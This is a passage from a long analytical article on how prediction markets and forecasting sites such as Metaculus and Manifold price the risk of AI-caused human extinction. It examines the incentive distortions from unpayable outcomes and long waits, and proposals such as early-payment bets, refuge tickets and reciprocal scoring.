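The remaining contradictions are mostly what one would expect when different people answer each question. A commenter on Besiroglu's post warned that this can make Metaculus forecasts on the same topic fairly inconsistent. According to Metaculus, the number of forecasters ranges from about 1,700 on extinction to 18 on the severity of a natural pandemic. Forecasters can answer one question and skip the others, and the site doesn't force the answers to agree.

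People also choose which questions to answer. Someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is absurd may give a low forecast for AI's share and skip the severity question, which assumes the catastrophe has happened. The 30% on that question may therefore come disproportionately from people who take the danger seriously. Multiplying the three forecasts would then combine one group's view of how likely a catastrophe is with another's view of how bad an AI catastrophe would be.

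Even people who have answered every question can make the forecasts inconsistent by updating only one of them. Suppose news about AI convinces forecasters that the chance of an AI catastrophe has doubled from 8.8% to 17.5%, while the risk from everything else stays at about 26%. They should raise the chance of a catastrophe from 35% to 44% and AI's share from 25% to 40%. If they change only AI's share, the calculated AI risk is 0.35 × 0.40 = 14%, a fifth lower than the 17.5% they believe.

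Metaculus could avoid much of this by multiplying each user's three answers together and taking the median of the products. The sample would be smaller, because only people who had answered all three questions would count, and it would still exclude anyone who refused to imagine an AI catastrophe.

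## Reading Manifold's play-money markets on AI extinction

Manifold's prices for AI extinction are much higher than Metaculus forecasts. In October 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 2% chance that AI would leave fewer than 5,000 people alive before 2100. The Manifold market *Will AI wipe out humanity before the year 2100* stood at 14% in June 2026, with 814 traders, according to *Manifold Creator*, the profile page of James Dillard, who created the market.

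The same page gives the trading volume as "$4.2M", meaning 4.2 million mana, Manifold's play money. Volume counts the same mana again each time somebody bets it, but this is still a lot for a Manifold market. Dillard's next-biggest market, on the 2026 basketball championship, had 197,000 mana of volume and 266 traders.

### Do prices rise with the deadline?

An extinction market with a later deadline should never have a lower price than one with an earlier deadline. *Probability of AI-caused disaster* collected prices for several of these markets, apparently in early 2025. A market by the user Martin Randall gave a 5% chance of AI extinction before 2030. The markets for 2060, 2080, 2100 and 2150 were all between 12% and 13%.

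These prices roughly pass the test, but they are oddly flat. Taken literally, they imply at most about a 1% chance of AI extinction between 2060 and 2150. Traders may think humanity is probably safe if it survives the first few decades of powerful AI. It seems at least as likely that they have little reason to work out how the price of a 2150 market should differ from that of a 2100 one. Another user posted markets for 2200, 2300 and so on up to 3000, and hardly anyone traded on them.

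Eliezer Yudkowsky's market on AI extinction before 2030 fits less well. It stood at 13% when Randall's stood at 5%, which would leave almost no risk for the rest of the century. But Yudkowsky's market resolves N/A in 2027, so its traders are betting on how the price will move before then. The price had already fallen from 21% in September 2023, according to the title of another market that Metastable lists in *Manifold Creator*.

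A plainer contradiction appeared at one point, apparently in 2023, when Manifold's *Will humanity go extinct before 2030?*, which covers every cause of extinction, traded at a lower probability than Randall's AI-only market. A trader called jack wasn't surprised, and blamed poor incentives and the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to find a detailed story more likely than the general event that includes it.

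Normally, a trader could make a safe profit by correcting this. Suppose 100 YES shares cost 4 mana in the any-cause market and 6 in the AI market. A trader could buy any-cause YES for 4 and AI NO for 94, paying 98 for a pair of bets that always returns at least 100. But YES holders can't collect after extinction, so only the NO shares are likely to pay. The trader does better by skipping the YES shares and making 6 mana instead of 2. Buying NO pushes the AI price down somewhat, but nobody has a reason to push the any-cause price up.

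### How far one bet moves the price

Traders on Manifold can bet without finding someone to take the other side. Manifold first matches a new bet with any limit orders, which are standing offers to trade at a stated price. The rest of the bet goes to an automated market maker, a program that holds a pool of YES and NO shares and sets the price by formula.

Manifold's *Maniswap* explains the formula in its simplest form. If the pool holds y YES shares and n NO shares, the program keeps their product constant, and the market's probability P follows from the balance between them:

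y × n = k

P = n / (y + n)

A pool of 3 YES and 2 NO shares has a k of 6 and a probability of 2/5, or 40%. When someone bets 1 mana on YES, the program turns it into one YES share and one NO share, which are together always worth 1 mana, and adds both to the pool. The pool now has 4 YES and 3 NO shares, a product of 12. To bring the product back to 6, the program gives the trader 2 YES shares, leaving 2 YES and 3 NO. The probability is now 3/5, or 60%.

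In general, a bet of m mana on YES moves the probability to (n + m)² / ((n + m)² + k). The next table applies this formula to a market at 14% for pools that opened with different numbers of shares.

| Shares of each kind when the pool opened | Price after a 10-mana YES bet | After 100 mana | After 1,000 mana |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | 39% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 500 | 15% | 27% | 85% |
| 5,000 | 14% | 15% | 27% |

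A new user could almost double the price in even the largest of these pools with their free 1,000 mana. Manifold uses a modified version of the formula, so the figures on a live market will differ somewhat.

Limit orders can make a market much harder to move. If a trader has a standing order to bet 5,000 mana on NO at 15%, other traders have to spend about 880 mana on YES before the price can rise above 15%.

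Other people may also reverse a price change by betting against it. *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (2025) reports an experiment that placed bets to shift prices at random across 817 Manifold markets. Prices then moved back substantially, though some markets recovered more than others. The same happened in a follow-up on markets whose currency could be exchanged for dollars.

### Nine traders and thirteen answers

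Ihor Kendiukhov's Manifold market on which organization would be responsible if AI wiped out humanity had no such protection. In an earlier snapshot, the market had eight traders and OpenAI stood at 24%. By a later one, the market had gained one trader and 50 mana of volume, and OpenAI had risen to 48%. NVIDIA, Amazon and a decentralized open-source project had each fallen from 28% to 20%, and Microsoft from 20% to 15%.

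The market had 325 mana of liquidity (the mana available to trade against), or 25 for each of its 13 answers. If each answer's pool opened with 25 YES and 25 NO shares, the formula implies that a bet of about 10 mana caused each of the five changes. Five such bets total 50 mana, exactly the increase in volume. So the ninth trader probably doubled OpenAI's probability with a bet of about 10 mana, which is 1% of the free mana a new user receives.

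The later prices add up to 365%, which isn't an error in itself because several answers can resolve YES. When a user asked how many could, Kendiukhov replied "many", and he later changed "organization" in the title to "organization(s)".

Because several answers can be right, the total is the expected number of correct ones, so these prices imply that between three and four of the 13 would be responsible. That seems high, since under the rules only one developer counts unless several AI systems were each necessary. Probably nobody has bothered to bet the less plausible answers down. Kendiukhov called the probabilities "meaningless" when the market was new and empty, and they haven't improved much after a few hundred mana of trading.

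### The cost of waiting until 2100

Someone who is certain that AI won't wipe out humanity can buy 100 NO shares in Dillard's market for about 86 mana and receive 100 mana in 2100. That is a return of 16% over more than seventy years, or about 0.2% a year. In January 2026, a user commenting on Manifold's *New financial system* (2026) complained of having no mana left for a market that offered a 5% return over three years, roughly eight times the annual rate of Dillard's.

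Loans let users spend mana elsewhere while they wait for a market to resolve. Each day, Manifold lends users between 1% and 3% of the value of their positions, interest-free, until the loan on a position equals what they paid for it. At 1% a day, our NO buyer would have her 86 mana back in a little over three months and would still own the shares. Manifold would deduct the loan from her 100 mana payout in 2100.

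But on a free account, total loans can't exceed the value of the user's positions minus existing loans, and loans on a single market can't exceed 5% of that amount. A user close to the overall limit who borrows against a market that resolves in 2100 can borrow less against one that resolves next month. In response to the 2026 changes, some traders said they would avoid long-term markets.

Paying subscribers can also take margin loans at 0.03% a day, which compounds to almost 12% a year. If our NO buyer borrowed her 86 mana this way until 2100, she would owe more than 250,000 mana in interest and earn 14 mana from the bet.

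Extinction markets may not qualify for loans. To qualify, a market must be publicly listed, ranked and at least a day old, with more than ten traders. Manifold's *Guidance for running a market* says moderators may remove the ranking from markets that can never resolve, and gives "Will all humans die by AI?" as its example. Without loans, the buyer can't use the 86 mana elsewhere until they find a good time to sell.

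In January 2026, Manifold offered 5% annual interest on open positions, enough to multiply a stake more than thirtyfold by 2100. It soon withdrew the offer, partly because users were creating fake markets to collect the interest.

*Problems with Manifold's Loan System* argues that interest is the better remedy because it compensates traders for waiting, whereas a loan only returns part of their stake some time after they bet. *Margin loans are good* replies that most users care little about small differences in expected profit, and are instead put off by the lack of feedback and by doubt about whether Manifold will still exist in 2029. For a market that ends in 2100, the second argument seems stronger, because interest is worthless if the site has closed.

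Traders also have to guess what mana will be worth. Until May 2024, 100 mana could fund a $1 donation to charity. *You probably want to donate any Manifold currency this week* warned users that the same donation would soon cost 1,000 mana. Manifold explained in *Why pivot* that it had sold about $130,000 of mana but was on track to pay out more than $500,000 in donations. It promised not to change the rate again.

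The change was meant to allow cash payouts, but by March 2025 Manifold had shut down its cash-prize markets because too few people used them. Someone who buys NO therefore has little to gain in 2100 except a higher score on the site.

### Signs of an informative market

The number of traders is the easiest thing to check, and many markets have too few to be informative. Manifold's *If humanity survives to 2100, what will experts believe*, which a poll of experts will settle, is at 38%, based on 17 traders and 388 mana of trading.

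Ample liquidity doesn't make a market's prices consistent if nobody trades to correct them. Manifold's *Conditional on the following events, before 2100* had about 4,000 mana of liquidity but only two traders. Its prices for AI reducing humanity to fewer than 5,000 people ranged from 4% to 66%, depending on what else happens first. The price was 13% if revenue from deep learning doubles every two years until 2030 and 5% if it doesn't, which implies an overall chance between 5% and 13%. But the price was 45% if someone shuts down an AI system before 2050 for seeking power and 13% if nobody does, which implies an overall chance between 13% and 45%. Both can hold only if the overall chance is exactly 13%, which would require the revenue growth to be certain and the shutdown to be impossible.

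Older markets may have deeper pools than new ones with the same number of traders. Manifold's *Does a market's liquidity increase as more people trade?* describes a rule under which the company added 20 mana to the pool for each of the first 100 traders. Now the creator pays for nearly all of the liquidity, according to a user's post titled *Keep giving market creators more tools*. Total volume also accumulates with age and can be large even if hardly anyone has traded for months, so the dates of recent trades are a better guide to current activity.

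It also helps to know who created the market and whether they have bet in it. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) explains that the creator not only decides the result but also chooses the opening probability and may trade. In a market with nine traders, the creator's bets could account for much of the price. Kendiukhov wrote that he would pick Anthropic, which was also the leading answer in his market, at 55%.

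Bots can make these signs harder to interpret. A bot that reacts only to price movements adds to the volume without reflecting an opinion about AI, though it may still be useful if it reverses a careless bet. Manifold's order records are public, so a reader can see whether a price came from dozens of people or from two accounts trading back and forth.

### Market or opinion poll

By these standards Dillard's market is one of the better ones, but some users think no extinction market is informative. Scrooge McDuck, in *Scrooge McDuck's Shortform*, wrote that such prices "trade more like opinion polls", because YES holders can't win and NO holders can earn more elsewhere. The commenter who likened Kendiukhov's markets to polls called them "mana-weighted", since people with more mana have more influence on the price.

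Some evidence supports taking these prices seriously. Traders can sell before a market resolves, so anyone who correctly predicts a shift in opinion can profit without waiting for 2100. The experiment on 817 markets also found that Manifold's prices are well calibrated overall (events priced at 30% happen about 30% of the time) and that traders partly undo arbitrary price changes, which doesn't happen in an ordinary poll.

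That accuracy may not extend to extinction. Calibration can only be measured on markets that have resolved, and a good overall record can hide errors on particular subjects. For example, *Crowds Believe in You* found that Manifold traders overestimate how often people achieve their own goals, even though those markets resolve often and give traders many chances to learn. Traders have had no such feedback on human extinction.

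Traders' arguments don't determine a price either. When someone objected to a 14% chance of extinction before 2030, jack multiplied five Metaculus forecasts, starting with the arrival of AGI, and got 3.6%. He then argued the true figure was much higher because the steps were correlated, and that 14% wasn't absurd. Someone else could use the same calculation to justify betting NO, and nothing that happens before 2030 is likely to prove either of them right.

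The 14% on Dillard's market is probably closer to a poll than to an ordinary market price, though with some protection against pranks. Manifold told its investors that a significant fraction of its active users came from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the trading firm Jane Street. These users may know more about AI than most people, but the price is weighted by mana, so the traders with the most influence are those who have done well betting on subjects such as elections and basketball.

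## Judging how an unpayable question distorts the forecast

Nobody will ever collect on a correct YES bet in Dillard's market, where the price of AI extinction before 2100 was 14% in June 2026. People often conclude that prices like this must be too low. The argument goes:

1. A YES share pays only if everyone is dead.
2. The dead can't use their winnings.
3. A self-interested trader therefore puts no value on a YES share.
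4. The price therefore understates the risk.

### Reasons to buy YES anyway

In a few cases, someone who bet on extinction could win and still collect. Manifold's market on extinction before 2030 counts only biological humans, so it would resolve YES if everyone had uploaded their minds to computers, and the uploaded bettors could still collect. Questions with a cutoff of 5,000 survivors could also leave some winners alive. *Futarchy, Xrisks, and near misses*, a post about betting on extinction risks, points out that many such disasters would be survivable or slow. A nuclear winter, for example, might take years to kill everyone. Markets would probably collapse, but they might not.

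These exceptions are worth very little to a trader. Someone who thinks extinction has a 20% chance of happening, and that she would have a 2% chance of collecting if it did, should pay at most 0.4 cents for a share that pays a dollar.

Resale matters much more, but it requires a buyer who has a reason to buy. *Will Jesus Christ return in an election year?* describes a real-money market with a similar problem. In 2025, Polymarket traders were paying about 3 cents for a share that would pay a dollar if Christ returned that year. They may have expected people who had bet on NO to need cash later for more exciting markets and sell their NO shares at a discount, which would raise the price of YES.

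This had already worked in 2024. In late October, YES shares on Kamala Harris winning safe Republican states such as Kentucky cost about 0.3 cents. On election day they cost about 1.5 cents, because NO holders wanted to free up money for other election bets. Anyone who bought in October and sold on election day got back five times their money, even if Harris had no chance of winning Kentucky.

Gizmodo's *Checking in on Polymarket* reports an even stranger motive for buying YES, from 2026. Traders had opened a second market on whether the odds of Christ's return would rise above 5%. Someone who had bet enough on that rise could profit by buying YES in the original market to push up the odds, even if those shares were certain to expire worthless.

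So a selfish trader may well value a YES share, but its price isn't tied to the risk of extinction. In an ordinary market, the last buyer can hold the share and collect if the event happens, so earlier buyers can base their price on the chance of a payout. A YES share on extinction is worth only what the next buyer will pay. Its price can follow opinion about AI or, just as easily, other traders' need for cash.

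Some people also buy shares to express a view. At 14%, 100 YES shares cost roughly 14 mana, less than 2% of what Manifold gives a new user. Someone who sincerely believes the risk is 20% might buy until the price reaches 20% and then stop, so these trades can be informative. They can also be jokes, and several readers of the post about Christ's return thought plenty of people would spend a few hundred dollars on a meme.

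Concern for reputation mostly pushes forecasts down. Forecasters who give extinction by 2030 a 30% chance may look foolish if it doesn't happen, but if it does, no one will be left to criticize those who gave it 0%. *Futarchy, Xrisks, and near misses* makes the same argument about traders, who gradually lose money if they overestimate the risk but lose nothing for underestimating it until the disaster happens. The post treats this failure to penalize underestimates as a bigger problem than the difficulty of collecting winnings after a disaster.

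### When nobody has a reason to correct the price

Even if every trader valued YES at zero, the price wouldn't fall to zero unless somebody bought NO, and NO is a terrible investment if it doesn't pay out until 2100.

Take a trader in late 2026 who puts extinction before the end of 2100 at 2%, and who discounts future money by 5% a year. One unit of money paid in 74 years is worth 1/1.05^74, or about 0.027 units, to her today. She thinks NO has a 98% chance of paying, so a NO share is worth

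0.98 × 0.027 = 0.0265

A NO share costs 1 minus the price of YES, so she buys NO only when YES costs more than 1 − 0.0265, or about 97%.

Her opinion about extinction hardly affects this. Someone certain that humanity will survive also waits to buy NO until YES costs about 97%, and someone who puts extinction at 50% waits until it costs almost 99%. Between 0% and 97%, none of them has a financial reason to buy either kind of share and hold it to the end, so a price of 1%, 14% or 60% would be equally unlikely to be corrected.

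People who already own shares would rather leave the market. A YES holder and a NO holder who both plan to wait until 2100 would both gain by redeeming their shares as a pair now and splitting the money, and they could agree on almost any split. Their exit would shrink the market without making its price more accurate.

Most of this gap comes from the wait. Comparing extinction with an event that people would survive, such as founding a city on Mars, shows how much. The table keeps the 2% probability and 5% discount rate but changes the time until payout.

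| Years until payout | She buys NO when YES costs more than | If winners could collect, she would buy YES when it costs less than |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 6.7% | 1.9% |
| 5 | 23% | 1.6% |
| 25 | 71% | 0.6% |
| 74 | 97% | 0.05% |

On a market about Mars in 2100, the trader would not want to buy or sell at any price from 0.05% to 97%. If the question were about extinction instead, that range would only extend down to zero, a difference of 0.05 percentage points.

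Being unable to collect matters far more when the deadline is one year away. A trader who put the risk at 50% would normally buy YES at up to 48 cents, but she has no reason to buy if she can't collect on extinction. Anyone certain of survival profits by buying NO whenever YES costs more than about 5 cents. If these skeptics had enough money, they would keep a one-year extinction market below roughly 5% even if half its traders thought the risk was high.

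Interest would make long markets behave more like short ones. If a platform paid our trader 5% a year on her position, she would buy NO once YES cost much more than 2%. This would remove the main reason prices stay too high, but it would give nobody a reason to buy YES when the price is too low. Manifold's loans have a similar effect in markets that qualify.

No interest rate can make up for a payout that nobody would be alive to collect. On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander's blog, a commenter suggested letting users exchange present money for future money at a market rate, so that a bet on 2050 would tie up less money today. Another asked whether inflation would be infinite if AI killed everyone, since no future payment could then be worth $50 today.

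### Scores that only survivors receive

Metaculus users don't tie up any money, so they lose nothing by waiting. But only survivors will receive a score. Suppose the risk of extinction is p and a forecaster reports q. If she counts only the scores that somebody will be around to receive, the extinction term drops out of her expected logarithmic score, which leaves

(1 − p) × ln(1 − q)

Since ln(1 − q) is zero when q is zero and negative for any higher q, her best forecast is q = 0 whatever p is. The scoring rule was designed to reward honesty, but here every forecaster does best by reporting that extinction is impossible, whatever they believe.

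On Metaculus, the lowest she can go is 0.1%. Suppose she believes the risk is 10%. These are her Baseline scores, assuming that she keeps the same forecast for the life of the question:

| Forecast | If humanity survives | If humanity goes extinct | Average, counting both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% (honest) | +85 | −232 | +53 |
| 0.1% | +100 | −897 | about 0 |

Honesty wins easily when both outcomes count. If nobody receives the extinction scores, the dishonest forecast earns her 15 extra points.

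In a remark they called "pseudo humorous", one commenter on the extinction question recommended entering the lowest possible probability, because it earns the most points if humanity survives and nobody will care about the result if it doesn't.

In a discussion of that comment, another forecaster replied that the extra points are almost worthless because, by 2100, the user will almost certainly be dead, Metaculus will have closed, or the user will have stopped caring about the points. He put the chance of Metaculus surviving at 6%, the chance of the user surviving at 1%, and the chance that such a user would still care at 15%. Multiplied together, these give about a one in 10,000 chance that the points will matter, so the 15 extra points are worth about 0.0015 of a point today. Even a slight wish to be accurate should outweigh that.

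This is a good reply to the charge that forecasters are gaming the question, but it also means that the score gives them almost no reason to think hard about it. That leaves goodwill, which Metaculus seems to rely on. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten, apparently from Metaculus, wrote that where extinction biases the incentives, "we encourage forecasters to predict their true beliefs".

The incentive is stronger for a question that closes in 2030, when most forecasters will still be alive and may still care about their scores. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) describes a forecaster in the top 1% on CSET-Foretell who was answering a question about whether the US government would bring an antitrust suit against Apple, Amazon or Facebook. He noted that YES would earn him a lot of points, whereas the question could only resolve NO in about five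 years, when "I wouldn't care about my Foretell predictions". That gave him a reason to forecast too high. On an extinction question, forecasters can only collect points if the answer is NO, so an impatient forecaster has a reason to forecast too low if the deadline is near and little incentive either way if it's 2100.

Bad incentives may distort forecasts even when nobody is deliberately gaming the scores. Sempere and Lawsen show that the scoring rule on another site, Good Judgment Open, could reward someone who believed an event had a 10% chance for reporting 74%. Early forecasts there on whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office were too high, which is consistent with that incentive, but Sempere and Lawsen doubt that anyone inflated them deliberately. People can pick up habits from the scores they receive. Nobody has received a score for predicting extinction before 2100, but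 users could bring habits from questions that resolve sooner.

### Questions that extinction would cancel

Extinction can also distort the forecast on a question that isn't about extinction. Imagine a market on whether a die will show 4, 5 or 6. A YES share that pays a dollar if it does is worth 50 cents. Suppose everyone dies if the die shows 1. YES then wins in three of the five outcomes that leave anyone alive to settle the bets. A trader who cares only about money they survive to spend should therefore pay up to 60 cents for the share, even though the probability of YES is still 50%.

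The calculation treats a bet interrupted by extinction as if the trader got her stake back. That is reasonable if she would otherwise have saved the money, because her savings would have become worthless too. If she would have spent it on a holiday before the extinction, she has lost the holiday, and 60 cents is a bit too much to pay for the bet.

In general, the distorted price is

P(event) × (1 − P(extinction, given the event)) / (1 − P(extinction))

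The 60-cent price is the probability of the event given that humanity survives. An unrelated risk of extinction doesn't change it. If there were also a 10% chance that an asteroid would kill everyone however the die landed, the price would still be 60 cents. Metaculus has the same problem, since a forecaster who cares only about scores in outcomes where humanity survives does best by reporting 60%.

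Events that make extinction less likely therefore look more probable than they are. Suppose a treaty to pause AI development has a true chance of 20%, and the risk of extinction before the deadline is 10% overall but 5% with a treaty. The price should then be 20% × 0.95/0.90, or about 21%. Events that make extinction more likely look less probable than they are, and the effect can be large for a very worried trader. Someone who thinks superintelligence has a 50% chance of arriving by 2035, and a 95% chance of killing everyone if it does, should pay less than 5 cents for a YES share.

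That example only works if everyone dies before the market settles. Suppose a president has a button that launches every nuclear weapon three weeks after someone presses it, and a market on whether anyone will press it settles as soon as someone does. Traders would win or lose their money while they could still spend it, so the later deaths wouldn't affect the price. A question that resolves on the day a company announces superintelligence should escape most of the distortion for the same reason.

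It can be hard to tell whether a price is too high or too low. A strict AI safety law might reduce the risk of extinction, which would make the price of a bet on its passing too high. But governments might pass such a law only after a frightening accident, in which case its passing would be a sign of danger and the price would be too low.

Winnings can also lose their value even if the bettor survives. Nuclear war markets usually pay in US dollars, which might buy very little after a nuclear war. A winning bet on successful AI policy might also be of little use if AI then made almost everything free.

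### How large the distortions are

The error on these related questions, in percentage points, can't exceed the trader's own estimate of the chance that everyone dies before the question settles. In the die example, that chance was 17% and the error was 10 points. Someone who agrees with the 1% on Metaculus's extinction question would therefore expect an error of at most one point on a related question closing in 2100, and less for earlier deadlines. No one appears to have measured this error in real prices.

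The evidence about the effect of waiting for a payout is much better. The market on Christ's return in 2025 is useful because nearly everyone puts the true probability at about zero, so almost the whole price of YES was an error. To push the price from 3% to 1%, traders would have had to lock up over $1 million until the end of the year for a return of about 1%. Bloomberg's *Bet Against Christ’s Return Pays 5.5% Annual Gain on Polymarket* (2026) reports that traders eventually put $3.3 million into the market. Waiting may not explain the whole price, because Polymarket also rewards people for posting offers to trade and, on markets this lopsided, requires them to post offers on both sides.

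Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, looked for the same discount across Polymarket. They selected contracts whose price stayed at 90 cents or more for at least a week and didn't later collapse, then calculated the return buyers could earn by holding them until payout. Depending on the method, traders seemed to require an average of about 3% to 7% a year. Adjusting for this return removed 48–88% of the tendency for near-certain contracts to look more underpriced the longer they had to run. Some of the measured return could compensate buyers for real doubt about the outcome, so the return they require for waiting alone may be lower.

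If traders required the same returns until 2100, a dollar certain to be paid that year would be worth between 1 and 11 cents today. The price of YES on an extinction market could then reach 89% at the lower rate of return, or 99% at the higher rate, before anyone found it worthwhile to bet on NO. But this is a long extrapolation, because Polymarket has never settled a contract that ran for decades.

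Studies of shorter waits disagree about how much prices move. In *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, Page and Clemen (2013) analyzed more than 500,000 trades on Intrade, a former prediction market, and found that markets on distant events overprice unlikely outcomes. With over 100 days to go, the errors at prices of 20 and 80 cents were between 4.7 and 10.9 percentage points.

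Maresca (2026), in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, found a much smaller effect in simulated markets. In each market, ten AI traders received good but incomplete evidence about an event with a true probability of 5% or 95%. Extending the wait from four days to two years increased the pricing error by only 0.72 percentage points, while theory predicted an increase of about 6. Paying interest on positions removed about 83% of the increase, and the share of wealth that traders put into the market rose from 17% to 62%.

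The simulation's advantage is that Maresca knew the true probabilities, whereas Page and Clemen had to infer the errors from how often events happened. But AI traders told to maximize their wealth may correct small errors that people would ignore. Traders in both studies could collect on a correct YES bet, so neither study measures how far a price falls when traders can't collect.

The best evidence of how much an unpayable question distorts the forecast is indirect. If everyone on Metaculus forecast to maximize their score, the community prediction on extinction would be 0.1%, the minimum. In January 2025, the community prediction on jzima's question was 1%, with the middle half of the forecasts between 0.1% and 8%. So at least a quarter of the weight was at the minimum, and another quarter was at 8% or above, where an honest forecaster gives up points.

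The forecasts at 0.1% could be strategic, or they could come from people who think extinction is extremely unlikely. If all of them were strategic and Metaculus removed them, the median, now 1%, would be somewhere between 1% and 8%. That correction could be large, but it requires every one of those forecasters to have given an insincere forecast to earn points that almost none of them will live to receive.

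Survivors-only scoring cannot explain some large disagreements between forecasts. In *Mantic Monday 1/29/24*, the "Paperclipalypse" forecast was seven times the forecast for extinction by 2100, even though people had a reason to go low on both because they would be scored only if they survived.

The closest thing to a test on Manifold is *If humanity survives to 2100*, a market that pays only if people are still around. Its traders predict what future experts will consider the right probability to have given in 2023 to AI causing extinction, or something worse, before 2075. In September 2025 the market stood at 38%, far above Dillard's, as we would expect if the inability to collect were holding Dillard's price down. But it has few traders, and they also have to wait until 2100, so the price could be badly wrong in either direction without anyone having a good reason to correct it.

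## Paying or scoring forecasters before the outcome is known

Nobody can collect on a correct bet on extinction after it happens, so several people have proposed rewarding forecasters beforehand. Some proposals move the payment to an earlier date, while others score forecasters against something observable before extinction, such as another group's forecasts.

### Paying the pessimist first

In January 2017, the economist Bryan Caplan sent Eliezer Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't ended the world by 1 January 2030, and nothing if it has. Because Caplan paid first, Yudkowsky can use the $100 in the meantime.

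The full terms are in Caplan's *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface, or if somebody deliberately ends the world with an AI under their control. The debt passes to Yudkowsky's heir if the heir inherits more than $200.

Let p be the chance that AI ends the world before 2030, and r the interest rate after inflation. The bet runs for 13 years, so both sides break even when

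100 × (1 + r)^13 = 200 × (1 − p)

p = 1 − (1 + r)^13 / 2

With no interest, the break-even probability is 50%. It falls to 35% at 2% interest, 17% at 4% and zero at about 5.5%. Caplan therefore said he was mainly betting that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%, since at that rate he could double his money without the bet.

The bet doesn't show that Yudkowsky put the risk above 35%. In the comments on Caplan (2017), the economist Scott Sumner asked how it differed from any other loan, since a mortgage would also go unpaid if the world ended. A pessimist who can borrow from a bank at less than 5.5% above inflation should prefer the bank, however likely she thinks extinction is. If she has savings that earn less than that, she should spend those instead.

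Someone who accepts Caplan's terms therefore either can't borrow more cheaply elsewhere or wants something other than money from the bet. Yudkowsky explained in the comments that he wanted Caplan's luck on the side of human survival, because he had lost two large bets in 2016 while Caplan kept winning. He added that the bet didn't necessarily represent "a strong epistemic stance".

Caplan also runs the risk that Yudkowsky won't repay him. At 2% interest, someone certain that humanity will survive would break even at a 35% chance of default. One commenter linked this risk to Yudkowsky's beliefs, presumably because a person who expects the world to end has little reason to save for 2030. Requiring Yudkowsky to set the money aside would protect Caplan, but it would leave Yudkowsky with less to spend before the world ends, and the point of paying him first is to let him spend the money by then.

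In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) reports that Greg Colburn has accepted the same terms, taking $250 up front and owing $500 in 2030. Because this bet has less than four years to run, the break-even probability at 2% interest is about 46%, which implies a risk of at least 14% a year, compared with 3.3% a year for the original bet.

Caplan thinks anyone who took AI doom seriously would borrow massively to enjoy the final years, and says he has never met an "AI doomer" who claimed to be doing so. But a person who puts doom at 60% still sees a 40% chance of having to repay the debt, and may care more about that than about a few years of extra spending. Colburn was the first person since Yudkowsky to accept Caplan's offer, so the two bets, totaling $350, are very weak evidence of what pessimists in general believe.

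### Tickets to a shelter

The economist Robin Hanson wanted an asset that strangers could trade and that would keep its value until shortly before a disaster. In *Refuge Markets*, he proposed tickets to a shelter, perhaps in a mine, with years of food and power. It would have forty hunter-gatherers or subsistence farmers, ten technicians and places for thirty amateurs. Each ticket would reserve an amateur place for a particular period. Its price should rise as people become more afraid of a disaster in that period, so a trader could sell at a profit long before any disaster.

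The last buyer of a refuge ticket gets a place in the shelter, whereas the last buyer of a YES share on extinction gets nothing useful.

Interest rates and general prosperity would affect ticket prices too. Hanson's *Compare Refuge, Resort* therefore pairs each refuge with an equally basic resort that offers little protection. The disaster indicator is the number of resort tickets needed to buy one refuge ticket.

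Suppose a week at the resort is worth $500 to a buyer who values her survival at $1 million, and the refuge would raise her chance of surviving a disaster by 50 percentage points. If the chance of a disaster that week is 0.1%, the refuge ticket is worth

$500 + 0.001 × 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $1,000

or two resort tickets. If the chance doubles, it is worth three. But it would also be worth three at the original 0.1% to someone who valued her survival at $2 million. The ratio can't be converted into a probability without knowing how much buyers value their lives, although a sudden change in it would still be informative.

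Hanson mainly wanted to compare policies. One ticket might be valid only if a government starts a geoengineering program, and another only if it doesn't. If the ratio is lower with the program, traders think the program reduces the risk.

Hanson doesn't expect ticket sales to cover the shelter's full cost, so it would need a subsidy. He cites a $2 million design that holds 36 people for four years, or just under $14,000 per person per year. A commenter predicted that people in power would confiscate the tickets as soon as war looked likely. Hanson later argued that prices would remain useful if the refuge had a substantial chance of honoring its tickets, and that the policy comparison would fail only if the refuge was noticeably less likely to honor them under one policy than under another.

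A more basic problem is that ticket prices can measure fear of an AI catastrophe but not fear of extinction. A refuge ticket is worth more than a resort ticket only because of disasters that would kill people outside the refuge and spare those inside. Humanity would survive any such disaster, and fear of an AI that would also kill everyone in the refuge adds nothing to the price.

### Predicting another group's forecasts

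Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, proposed splitting forecasters into two groups that can't communicate with each other. Each person earns more the closer her forecast is to the other group's median forecast. If she expects that group to be careful and honest, her best guess at their median is also her best guess at the truth. *Mantic Monday 11/15* calls the most accurate answer a Schelling point, an answer people choose because they expect others to choose it.

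Forecasters who are rewarded for agreeing with each other can settle on an answer that took little work. Karger and colleagues imagine three people who forecast how many people pandemics will kill over the next century and win a prize only if their forecasts match. A forecaster who does no work would say zero, one who does a quick search would say 100 million, and one who does serious modeling would say 500 million. If all three say zero, none of them gains by changing her answer. But if they know that one of them always does the modeling, and expect anyone who does it to get the same result, the only stable answer is 500 million.

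Honesty is therefore the best strategy under fairly demanding conditions:

- Forecasters expect the other group to work hard and report honestly.
- People who study the question carefully expect to reach similar answers.
- Useful information is likely to reach both groups.
- Members of different groups don't coordinate their answers.

Karger and colleagues suggest large teams as a remedy for private information. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.5%, compared with 28% for a team of 12. Anyone who finds the article still has to persuade enough teammates to move the team's median.

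Questions about AI extinction violate the second condition, as the wide spread of forecasts on Metaculus shows. Under reciprocal scoring, someone who believes the risk is 50% but expects the other group's median to be 1% does best by reporting 1%. Reported forecasts could therefore converge without anyone changing their mind. Both groups could also copy the Metaculus figure instead of making their own forecasts.

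Karger and colleagues randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups and asked each person ten questions, on topics such as COVID-19, oil prices and the weather, whose answers would be known within weeks. One group could win prizes for accuracy, another for matching the forecasts of a panel of 17 superforecasters, and the third only by lottery.

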